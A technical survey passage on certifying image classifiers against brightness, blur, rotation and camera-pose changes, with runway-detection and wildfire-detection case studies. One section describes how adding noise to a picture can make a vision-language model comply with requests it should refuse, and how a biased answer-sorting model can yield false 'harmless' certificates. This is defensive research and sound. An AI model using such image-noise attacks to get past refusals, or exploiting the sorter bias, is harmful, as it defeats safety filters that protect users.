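Suppose the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.9 and the runner-up at most 0.1, the certificate covers every brightness shift smaller than 0.15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.38, in either direction.

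The random shift is below 0.384 with probability 0.9, so the worst base classifier for a brightening attack classifies the picture correctly only when the total shift is below 0.384. If someone first brightens the picture by α, the total shifts centre on α instead of 0, and more of them exceed 0.384.

| Brightness shift before the vote | Lowest possible share of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
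| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.384 | 50% |

At 0.384 the top class could lose its majority, so the certificate stops there. One round of sampling at the original picture covers the whole continuous range, so the method doesn't need to divide the range into slices or close gaps between test values.

### Transformations that combine

This argument depends on one property of the transformation. The smoothed classifier applies its random change to an image that someone may already have changed, so f receives an image that has gone through two changes. The theorem compares distributions of a single parameter. It therefore helps only if the two changes together equal one change of the original image. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if

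φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends on α and β but not on the image, and varies smoothly and reversibly with β. If γ is simply α + β, the transformation is additive.

Brightness is additive, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power, is resolvable but not additive, because the two powers multiply. A joint change of brightness and contrast is also resolvable but not additive. If the change has the form eᵏ(x + b), with k for contrast and b for brightness, then doing it twice gives a total contrast of k₁ + k₂ and a total brightness shift of b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. The second brightness shift is rescaled because the first contrast change has already scaled the pixel values. This makes the certificate longer to calculate.

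In Gaussian blur, the kernel's weights follow a bell curve whose width is the kernel radius. When one blur follows another, the squares of their radii add. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Blur is therefore additive if α stands for the squared radius. The resulting set contains a true Gaussian blur of every strength up to the limit, rather than the blends that Brückner and Lomuscio's method covers.

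Since a blur cannot be negative, neither can the noise. Li and colleagues compared three suitable distributions with equal variance, and the exponential distribution gave the largest certified radii on average on all three of their datasets. With exponential noise of mean m, and p_B set to 1 − p_A, the theorem certifies squared radii below

m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

This explains much of how the choice of noise affects the results. The ImageNet target was a squared radius of 36, a blur six pixels wide. With m = 10, the formula requires a top-class probability above 98.6%, and TSS certified 51.6% of the test images. With m = 5, the requirement rises to 99.96%, and TSS certified none. With m = 20, it falls to 91.7%, but the smoothed classifier must classify much blurrier copies. Its accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 59.2% to 53.2%, and its certified accuracy dropped to 48.4%.

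Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without an upper limit on pixel values, but real photographs have one. If a pixel of 0.9 is brightened by 0.4 and then darkened by 0.4, it returns to 0.9 when there is no limit. With a limit of 1, the first step stops at 1 and the second takes the pixel to 0.6. Additivity therefore fails as soon as parts of the picture saturate. Semantify-NN, by contrast, includes the limit.

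### Why two rotations are not one

Turning a sheet of paper by 15 degrees twice is the same as turning it by 30 degrees. For a digital image it is not, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels to fill the new grid, and two rotations blend twice. A row of six pixels shows the same effect with shifts:

original: 0 0 0 1 1 1
one shift of a full pixel: 0 0 0 0 1 1
two shifts of half a pixel: 0 0 0 0.25 0.75 1

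The half-pixel shifts move the edge to the right place but blur it. The pixel difference caused by this resampling is called interpolation error. In a rotated photograph, it occurs at nearly every pixel and depends on the picture, so no choice of γ can eliminate it. Rotation and scaling are therefore not resolvable.

TSS handles transformations such as rotation by adding noise to the pixels instead of the transformation parameters. It rotates the image to many angles across the range and applies ordinary pixel-noise smoothing to each rotated copy, which gives each copy a certified L2 ball. If all the balls have the same class and together cover the curve of rotated images, the smoothed classifier predicts that class at every angle in the range.

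Let R be the smallest of the certified radii, and let M be the largest distance from a rotated copy, at any angle in the range, to the nearest sampled copy. If M < R, the balls cover the curve and the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues call M the maximum interpolation error, although it also includes the ordinary movement of the picture from one angle to the next.

To bound M between the sampled angles, TSS uses the same kind of correction as DeepG. It places a finer grid of angles between each pair of neighbouring samples, measures the squared distances there, and adds a Lipschitz constant times the spacing of the fine grid. The constant comes from a formula in which each pixel contributes in proportion to its distance from the centre, and to the brightness and contrast of the few pixels that its source point passes as the angle changes.

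Using two grids saves a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 sampled angles with 200 finer ones for each interval. This required over 100,000 rotated images, which took less than two seconds on average, but the classifier only had to run at the 556 main angles. The bound on M depends only on the image, so the same calculation works for every model.

Running the classifier takes most of the computation. With up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, 556 angles could require 5.56 million runs for one image. To avoid this, TSS stops sampling at an angle as soon as its lower bound on the radius exceeds M, and abandons the certification of an image at the first angle that fails. It also blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, because corners entering or leaving the frame would change pixel values abruptly. This removes about 21% of a square image before classification.

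### Results from 2021

Li and colleagues drew 500 test images from each dataset and allowed an error probability of 0.1%. They trained the base networks on randomly altered images, because without that training a network's votes are too divided to certify. The table shows the ImageNet results. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network when an attacker searches for the worst parameter in the range. The same network scores 74.4% on unaltered images.

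| Change | TSS, unaltered images | TSS, certified | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Certifying robustness to brightness changes lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures by only about two points, and the classifier keeps nearly all of its remaining accuracy across the range of brightness changes. Certifying robustness to blur lowers accuracy more, but the smoothed classifier still does much better than an ordinary network.

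For rotation and scaling, however, TSS needed strong pixel noise to make the balls large enough, and for rotation that noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 74.4% to 46.2%. Under the same attack, the TSS model classified 37.8% of rotated images correctly, about the same as the ordinary network. For scaling it did worse, at 36.4% against 49.8%. For these two transformations, TSS certifies a quarter to a third of the images but is no more accurate in practice than the ordinary network. Halving the noise for rotation raised accuracy on unaltered images to 55.6%, but certified accuracy fell to 9.8% because the balls were too small.

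Each row also belongs to a different model, with its own training and noise. The figures for combined changes are the relevant ones for a deployed classifier that must withstand several changes at once. One model certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, over narrower ranges. Another certified 26.6% for 30-degree rotations with a 20% brightness change and a small amount of arbitrary pixel noise. That is a surprisingly small drop from rotation alone, and DeepG lost far more certificates when it combined changes on MNIST.

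On CIFAR-10, TSS reached 63.6% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees, against 10.6% for DeepG. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the gap was smaller, at 70.6% against 62.5%. Li and colleagues gave the older methods at most 1,000 seconds per image. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues later found that DeepG needed more than twice that long for the 10-degree range, so the time limit may explain part of the gap at 30 degrees. Super-DeepG has since made these deterministic proofs hundreds of times faster, so the case for smoothing on small images is weaker than it was in 2021. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the deterministic methods described earlier have no comparable result.

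The TSS model for combined changes was also fairly robust to corruptions it had no certificate for, such as fog, snow and frost. At the highest severity, it scored 67.4% on CIFAR-10, against 53.9% for an ordinary network, and 21.9% on ImageNet, against 18.3%. AugMix, a training method without certificates, scored 25.7% on ImageNet, higher than TSS.

### What the vote costs

*Position* (2025) describes vote aggregation as turning the model into a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate covers only that classifier, not the base one. With p_A = 0.9, the base classifier may misclassify one altered copy in ten, and it could also misclassify the original photograph. The guarantee therefore requires running the vote for every prediction.

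Prediction takes much less time than certification. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter needed 110 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 noisy copies, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies. With fewer copies, however, the classifier abstains more often because the vote is too close. Their classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions without violating the certificate. A change just inside the certified radius may leave the top class with barely more than half of the probability. That class is still correct, but a classifier using an ordinary number of copies will often abstain.

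The number of copies also limits how large a certificate can get. Even if the model assigns every copy to the same class, a finite sample cannot show that p_A is exactly 1. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous copies show only that p_A is above 0.933, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5σ. With 1,000 copies the limit is about 2.5σ, and with 100,000 it is 3.8σ, so the limit grows much more slowly than the number of model runs. TSS usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics processor of modest power.

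The error probability is a smaller concern than the loss of accuracy and the running time, which are much harder to reduce. At 0.1% per image, a test set of 500 images should contain at most 0.5 false certificates on average, and a user can lower this probability with more samples.

### Changes without a formula

Many common image changes are neither additive nor close to it. In defocus blur, for example, a lens spreads each point of light into a disc, and two discs in succession don't make a larger disc. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a separate network to imitate such a change. This surrogate network encodes the image as one list of numbers and the parameter θ as another, adds the two lists, and decodes the sum into the altered image:

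altered image ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

Inside the sum, a change of parameter acts by addition, which is what smoothing needs. A second application still causes trouble, because the altered image has to pass through the encoder F₂ again, and the result does not match pure addition exactly. GSmooth covers the mismatch with a second source of noise, which it adds to the encoded list. If σ₁ is the noise on the parameter, σ₂ the noise on the encoding and d the largest mismatch in how fast the two encodings change with the parameter, the certified radius is

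R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M*), with M* = √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

When d is zero, this formula reduces to the one for additive changes. A larger mismatch shrinks the radius. Adding more noise to the encoding counteracts this shrinkage but lowers accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth reached 44.6% certified accuracy for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur, two transformations for which earlier methods had no certificates. On MNIST it reached 93.9% and 89.2%. The CIFAR-10 result for defocus blur is low because the smoothed classifier itself was weak, not because the proof is loose. When Hao and colleagues attacked the same model directly, its accuracy was 25.5%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth reached 65.6% certified accuracy, compared with 70.6% for TSS, which has a bound designed for rotation.

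GSmooth first certifies the surrogate network's version of the blur. Hao and colleagues prove that the certificate carries over to the real blur with a somewhat smaller radius, as long as the surrogate's error is small. The values used for that error and for the mismatch d have to hold over the entire range of parameters, because underestimating either would make the stated radius too large.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) is also limited to resolvable changes. For each combination of changes, TSS requires someone to derive the worst case by hand. General Lipschitz instead estimates numerically how fast the smoothed probability of the top class can fall as the parameters change, then adds up the possible loss along a path that starts at the unaltered image. If the top class still has a majority at the end of the path, the certificate covers every point on the path.

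On ImageNet, the method of Korzh and colleagues reached 66% certified accuracy for gamma correction with powers from 0.5 to 2, compared with 54% to 61% for an earlier smoothing method. For joint changes of contrast and brightness it reached 62%, against 59% for TSS. It did badly on combinations that included shifts, with only 6% for contrast, brightness and shifts of up to 15 pixels. Korzh and colleagues explain that so much random alteration often pushes the true class below half of the votes, and their method cannot certify a prediction when that happens.

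With 1,000 copies per image, certifying 500 images took between about 1,350 and 2,900 seconds. The numerical bounds add an approximation error to the usual sampling error, which Korzh and colleagues found insignificant with enough samples. The method does not cover rotation. Research on smoothing for such changes continues with *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026).

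### Models that answer in words

A vote needs a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model produces free text. Two answers that differ by a comma would count as different classes, so hardly any answer would get a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a second language model that sorts the answers. It can label each answer as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible commands, or group it with others that mean the same. Each answer then counts as a vote for its label, command or group.

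Seferis and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with requests it should refuse. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can make such a model comply by adding noise to an accompanying picture. They added Gaussian noise to the pixels and kept the text fixed, so their certificates cover L2 balls around the picture, not rotations or blur. The radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000, close to the ratio of the limits, 1.5σ and 2.5σ. A vote took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000 on four data-centre processors. An ordinary answer took about 1.6 seconds.

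Seferis and colleagues prove that, with two groups and a sorting model whose error rate ε is below one half, the measured share of the majority group is still a valid lower bound on its true share. The proof makes the strong assumption that the sorter mislabels both groups at the same rate. Suppose instead that it never mislabels harmless answers but passes 20% of harmful ones as harmless. If only 45% of the model's answers are truly harmless, the measured harmless share is 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 56%. The vote then certifies "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. The certificate still correctly guarantees that the two models together will keep giving the same label, but it doesn't guarantee that a person would agree with that label.

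An attacker may also change the picture and the text at once. Separate certificates for the picture and the text do not cover this case, because each change alone might reduce the majority from 90% to 60% while both together push it below half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the picture, replaces some of the words at random, and computes the worst case for the two changes together.

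They tested the joint method on a safety filter, using 400 examples made from internet memes in which the picture and text are harmless separately but not together. On the 100 examples for which at least one method could certify something, the joint method certified an average L2 radius of 3.76 for the picture with one token (a word or piece of a word) added to the text. Smoothing the picture alone gave 3.99. The joint method tolerated an average of 3.07 added tokens, close to the 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing.

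These radii depend on an unusual voting rule. The filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the votes are unsafe, or about one copy in 22,000, instead of more than half. This makes it far easier to certify that an unsafe input will stay flagged, but the filter is likely to flag many harmless inputs too. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less useful on ordinary inputs. Their default procedure uses 10,000 copies and takes about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running the model. A faster version takes 44 seconds but certifies smaller changes.

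## Camera motion in front of a runway classifier

TSS can certify rotations of up to 30 degrees, but its mathematics doesn't justify choosing 30 as the limit. For a camera on an aircraft, an engineer can justify a limit, because aircraft bank only so far on approach and stay within a known distance of the runway's centreline. However, the formula for the image change is harder, because turning or moving a camera changes the perspective in a way that rotating, shifting, scaling or shearing a flat image cannot reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for flat scenes and extends deterministic linear bounds to it.

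### From camera pose to pixel values

A homography is the mapping between two photographs of the same flat surface from different viewpoints. It keeps straight lines straight, but it can turn a square into a lopsided four-sided shape. For a camera without lens distortion, it is

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change in position. The direction n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the camera's distance from it.

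As with ordinary rotation, software works backwards from each new pixel to a source point in the original image. Take yaw, a turn to the left or right by an angle ψ. If a pixel lies a distance a to the side of the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels, the formula for the source point's sideways position simplifies to

f · tan(ψ + β), with β = arctan(a/f).

In an image 32 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 27.7. Perspective stretches the image unevenly, so a turn of 1 degree moves the source point by 0.48 pixels at the centre and 0.65 at the edge. A turn of 5 degrees moves it by 2.4 pixels at the centre and 3.4 at the edge.

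The tangent grows without limit as ψ + β approaches 90 degrees, so no Lipschitz constant exists for a range that includes that angle. Reaching it in Durand and colleagues' experiments would have taken a turn of at least 72 degrees, far outside the ranges they tested. Within those ranges the tangent is steepest at one end, which limits how fast the source point can move. Combined with the steepest brightness change in the image, this limits how fast the pixel's value can change. The remaining steps are those of DeepG and PWL, which fit lines to sampled values and then shift them until they bound the pixel's value at every angle. Durand and colleagues use two line segments above the curve and two below. They also made PWL faster, cutting the time to compute bounds for plain 5-degree rotations on CIFAR-10 from 910 seconds per image to 99.

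The bounds then go to VENUS, a verifier that is complete for the set the lines enclose. A counterexample it finds may be an image that no camera position would produce, so failure to certify the network does not prove that it fails in practice.

### Certified shares by axis

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. Each row of the table varies one number, from zero up to the stated limit, and keeps the other five at zero.

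| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll only rotates the image, and in this setup a sideways move only shears it. Durand and colleagues explain the higher shares for these two by noting that they involve no perspective and that training often includes such changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their formulas a vertical move also involves no perspective and only stretches the image vertically, yet they certified just 24% of the CIFAR-10 images for it.

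The certified share depends heavily on the width of the range. For yaw on MNIST, it was 76% for a range of 1 degree, 57% for 3 degrees, 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. The shares in the table are lower limits on robustness, and they may be loose because each range was bounded in one pass. As with DeepG, splitting the ranges into narrower slices, which Durand and colleagues mention as the usual remedy, would probably raise these shares.

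Bigger networks did worse. On MNIST, the share for yaw fell from 25% with two layers to 15% with four and 7% with six.

The zeros for traffic signs probably have little to do with perspective. The network comes from an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which tools try to prove or refute a shared list of claims. It restricts its internal weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), no tool proved any of the 45 claims about this network and two similar ones under small independent pixel changes, and the best tool refuted 36. A network that fragile was unlikely to earn certificates for camera motion. (In the camera-motion tests, 178 of the traffic-sign checks also ran out of time.)

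### The runway classifier

The runway experiment used LARD, a collection of runway pictures as seen from an approaching aircraft. The classifier detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach or climb away and try again. Durand and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. They labelled a picture "visible" if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and "not visible" if it covered less than one, and dropped everything in between. The classifier labelled 594 of 656 test pictures correctly. Its training included random rotations and perspective distortions but nothing designed to make certification easier.

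In a sample of pictures that the network classified correctly, 16% were certified as robust to camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% to turns of up to 1 degree.

With a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree turn shifts a picture of this size by about half a pixel. That is a large change for a sharp edge, as the earlier example showed, though a person would hardly notice it.

The 16% is harder to interpret because the paper gives no camera height for this experiment. The homography uses the movement t only in the ratio t/d, where d is the distance, so a 10-centimetre move has ten times the effect at a height of 3 metres that it has at 30. On a typical 3-degree approach, an aircraft 280 metres before the start of the runway is about 31 metres up. At that height, a sideways move of 10 centimetres shifts the bottom row of a 32-row picture by about a twentieth of a pixel, and the rows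 above it by less. If the experiment used a realistic height, the network lacked certificates for 84% of the sample under an almost invisible change, but if the height was a few metres, the changes were much larger than those a real landing camera would see from the same move.

Durand and colleagues describe the results as practical vulnerabilities. That overstates the evidence, because they report no camera pose at which the runway classifier's output changes.

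### Flat ground and invented edges

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the terms describing the flat surface disappear from the formula. The homography is then exact for any scene, even one that isn't flat. If the camera changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. The method assumes that the scene is flat and nothing blocks the view.

An airfield is nearly flat except for its buildings. For a level camera that moves sideways over flat ground, the formula shifts pixels above the horizon in the opposite direction to those below it. A control tower that rises above the horizon would actually shift in the same direction as the ground at its base, so in that part of the picture the certificate covers images the camera could not take.

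The MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign experiments use the same ground-plane formula, so a sideways camera move shears the picture. An upright sign facing the camera would only shift sideways. The last three rows of the table therefore describe road markings better than they do traffic signs.

When a camera turns or moves, new scenery enters the frame, and a method that starts from one photograph has to fill it in, usually with black padding. On CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images for a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees with black padding, and 42% when they mirrored the picture at its edge or repeated its outermost pixels. At 5 degrees the choice hardly mattered, and they certified between 7% and 9% of images. Mirroring looks more natural, but the filled-in area is still made up, and the real scene there might contain another runway.

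### Tiny movements in a scanned room

The scene does not have to be flat if a three-dimensional scan of it is available. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaRoom, a benchmark that uses a dense cloud of points scanned from indoor rooms. Its designers projected the points into images of 32 by 56 pixels for camera positions within a small range, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. A verifier then has to show that a classifier with 20 object classes gives the same answer for every image within those limits.

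The movements are about 0.00001 metres (roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair) and 0.00025 degrees. The runway ranges were 10,000 times as large for distance and 4,000 times as large for angle.

Under these limits, the best tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* proved 93 of 100 claims and refuted 6. Even such small movements can make a claim fail, because each pixel shows the nearest scanned point in its direction, and its value can jump when a different point comes to the front. The benchmark also lets every pixel vary independently within its limits, so a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together. The proofs are deterministic, but they cover the real camera only if the scan and the recorded limits are accurate.

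### A blur model from the sensor's manufacturer

Optics can also define a perturbation set. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems that looks for new fires in infrared images. From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel, and the lens spreads its signal over a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The spread varies slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances.

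The manufacturer provides a function for this blur. It takes the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel and a number for the spread, and returns the 25 values of the patch. Refaeli and colleagues added the fire's intensity as a fourth parameter. They asked whether the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four parameters within the sensor's operating ranges.

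The verifier could not handle the manufacturer's function, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and fed that network's output into the detector. The verifier could then treat the two as one network with four inputs. For 2,011 background pictures, it proved the property in 548 cases, found a counterexample in 212, and timed out after four hours in the other 1,251. (The paper's setup section gives 1,698 backgrounds, but its results add up to 2,011.) Proofs took 2.2 hours on average, and counterexamples took 44 seconds.

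These proofs are deterministic, but they apply only to the imitation network. Refaeli and colleagues checked on sample settings that the network's error stayed below the sensor's noise, and left a proof for all settings to future work. With a proven limit on the error, the verifier could widen the range of each of the 25 values by that amount, and the proofs would also cover what the network imitates.

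They also checked a simpler property with one parameter, that making the fire up to twice as intense never lowers the score below its original value. The altered images form a straight line, as in the blend between a sharp and a blurred picture. The verifier settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes. It proved the property in 1,134 cases and found in the other 877 that a more intense fire could lower the score, though not necessarily below the alarm threshold.

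A simulator put the fire in the scene, so the correct answer stays the same at every setting, and no person has to judge whether the altered pictures still show a fire. For an ordinary photograph, it is only an assumption that the correct answer stays the same after the picture is altered.

### Ranges from stated operating conditions

Engineers call the conditions in which a system must work its operational design domain. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines one for landing with a camera. It extends from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold. The aircraft must stay within 3 degrees of the centreline, measured from the threshold, and its nose may point between 15 degrees down and 5 degrees up. The limits for yaw and roll depend on the distance.

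| Distance before the threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 30° either way |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 15° either way |
| 2,500 to 280 m | up to 18.5° either way | up to 10° either way |

An engineer turns these limits into a perturbation set by subtracting the pose at which the camera took the photograph. If the limits allow 10 degrees of roll either way and the aircraft was already rolled 8 degrees to the right, the set should include 2 more degrees to the right and 18 to the left. A range of 10 degrees either side of the photograph's pose would include poses outside the operating conditions and miss some inside them.

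The certified ranges are far smaller than these limits. At 2,500 metres, 3 degrees from the centreline is 131 metres to either side, while the runway certificates cover 10 centimetres. In the farthest segment, dividing yaw, roll and pitch into 1-degree steps gives 48 × 60 × 20, or 57,600 combinations, for a single aircraft position. Each certificate also applies to only one photograph. The dataset of Bougacha and colleagues has about 110,000 pictures from 260 airports, and certifying a small range around each of them would still leave most camera poses uncovered.

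Theau and Ducoffe tested much wider ranges, using a search instead of a proof. They based their roll limits on flight conditions: up to 5 degrees for ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees for heavy turbulence, and 20 to 30 degrees for extreme events such as severe wind shear. Airliners rarely bank more than 30 degrees.

Close to the runway, more than 90% of pictures failed at a roll of about 15 degrees, which is outside the 10 degrees that Bougacha and colleagues allow there. Beyond 4,500 metres, that failure rate required a roll of 30 degrees, which the operating conditions permit. The margin close to the runway is less reassuring than it sounds, because many pictures may fail at much smaller rolls and the added roll comes on top of any roll already in the picture.

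In another test, Theau and Ducoffe combined up to 10 degrees of roll with contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4. Within two seconds of search per picture, the median position error passed 1,000 metres, up from about 200 metres on unaltered pictures. Each failure is a specific altered picture that makes the software fail, which a missing certificate does not provide. The search's guarantee in the limit also requires the software to keep tracking the same runway candidate throughout the range. Losing the runway breaks this condition, and Theau and Ducoffe count such a loss as a 5,000-metre error. They exclude camera translation because it could make the software switch candidates.

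### What aviation rules ask for, and what the ranges omit

Aviation standards are one reason for the interest in proofs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Engineers can trace conventional software back to written requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so in practice they often only test it on images held out of training. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark, notes that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to be approved. Durand and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from the US and European aviation regulators as their reason for starting with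 a low-risk task, in which the classifier only advises a pilot.

The stated operating conditions also omit much of what a landing camera sees. Bougacha and colleagues assume optimal weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot show night scenes or bad weather, and they include only runways with standard threshold markings. Theau and Ducoffe use contrast as a stand-in for cloud and sun glare. They apply a single contrast factor to the whole picture, but real glare can wash out one end of the runway and leave the rest unchanged. Covering such glare would require a formula for its position and strength. The homography method also does not cover vehicles that block the view of the runway.

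Repainting a runway can cause errors even if the network works perfectly. Bougacha and colleagues found that the public database of runway corners is usually off by a few metres, and that the error can be larger after crews repaint the markings. The kind of landing software that Theau and Ducoffe tested finds the corners in the picture and compares them with their recorded positions to work out where the aircraft is. If the records are out of date, the calculated position will be wrong, and a proof about camera motion would not detect the error.

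## Valid certificates that people contradict

A valid certificate can accompany a wrong answer in two ways. The true class may change inside the perturbation set, so that a classifier that provably keeps its answer should have changed it. Or the classifier may already be wrong about the picture it receives, and the certificate then guarantees the same wrong answer for everything nearby. Researchers have produced both failures on purpose, using norm balls, and neither depends on the shape of the set. (Certificates can also simply be false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports cases in which rounding errors in the running network broke a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic. In the experiments below, nothing is wrong with the proof.)

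### Digits that change class within the limit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues study what they call invariance adversarial examples. Such an image x′ lies within the allowed distance of x, and the model assigns both images the same class, f(x′) = f(x), but people assign them different classes, O(x′) ≠ O(x). In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's classification changes while people's stays the same.

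The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image collection for which anyone had trained networks to resist large pixel changes. One of these networks had a certified accuracy of 87% for L∞ changes of up to 0.4. It was trained with CROWN-IBP, which computes layer-by-layer bounds during training so that the finished network is easy to certify.

Tramèr and colleagues set out to turn a digit into another digit with a limited change. They looked for a training image of another class that resembled the original, searching among the 7s and 4s for a 1, for example. They made rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies of these candidates, picked a close match, and moved each pixel's value in the original towards the match by no more than the limit. The procedure doesn't use a classifier, so the same pictures can test any model. They made 100 pictures with a limit of 0.3 and 100 with 0.4.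 One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new digit. People all gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two.

| Limit | Method | Images whose label changed |
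|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

On the automatic images with a limit of 0.4, the certified network gave 96% of the images their original test label. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%), and on 12% of the handmade images. A network that always repeated the old label would score about the same, since people kept that label for roughly 63% and 12% of the images. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the stability that the certificate guarantees. If 87 of the 100 originals had certificates, as the test-set average suggests, then at least 24 of the 37 images that people relabeled lay inside a certified ball, so the network was provably wrong on them.

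Such a network can do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. A classifier could round every pixel to 0 or 1 with very little loss of accuracy, and because rounding removes any change below 0.5, it would be robust at 0.4. But people can read a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 on a black background, which rounding would erase. The test set has no digits drawn that way, so it doesn't show this difference. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example from MNIST, where the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

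Training for robustness made this failure more common. Among the automatically generated images that people relabeled at a change size of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. The sample is small, but other robust networks also agreed less often than the ordinary one, and agreement was lower when the training limit was larger. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training raised agreement, but it remained below the ordinary network's.

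For photographs, the usual limits are much tighter, and there is less evidence of this failure. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25 brightness steps out of 256 misled people on CIFAR-10, and in which 16 steps made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They report no such case at the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps. In their own ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while the certificates of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter mostly have radii of around 1 or less. So current certificates for photographs are probably too small for this failure to matter much. It would become more serious if methods could certify larger balls. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this fault would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

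### Setting the range for rotation, blur and darkness

A range of angles can contain a change of class too. As a 6 is turned upside down into a 9, it passes through an angle at which most people would hesitate, though the exact angle depends on the handwriting. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way stops well short of that angle, but a certificate for every angle would also cover the 9. If the test set also contained the upside-down picture, labelled as a 9, the two images would have exactly the same rotated copies, so no classifier could be both correct and certified for every angle on both.

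The right limit also depends on the class. An 8 or a 0 is still the same digit after any rotation. A method that allowed wider ranges for these digits would need to be given the digit's identity, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. Using a single range for the whole dataset avoids this problem, but the range has to be narrow enough for the class that can be rotated least before it stops looking like the same digit.

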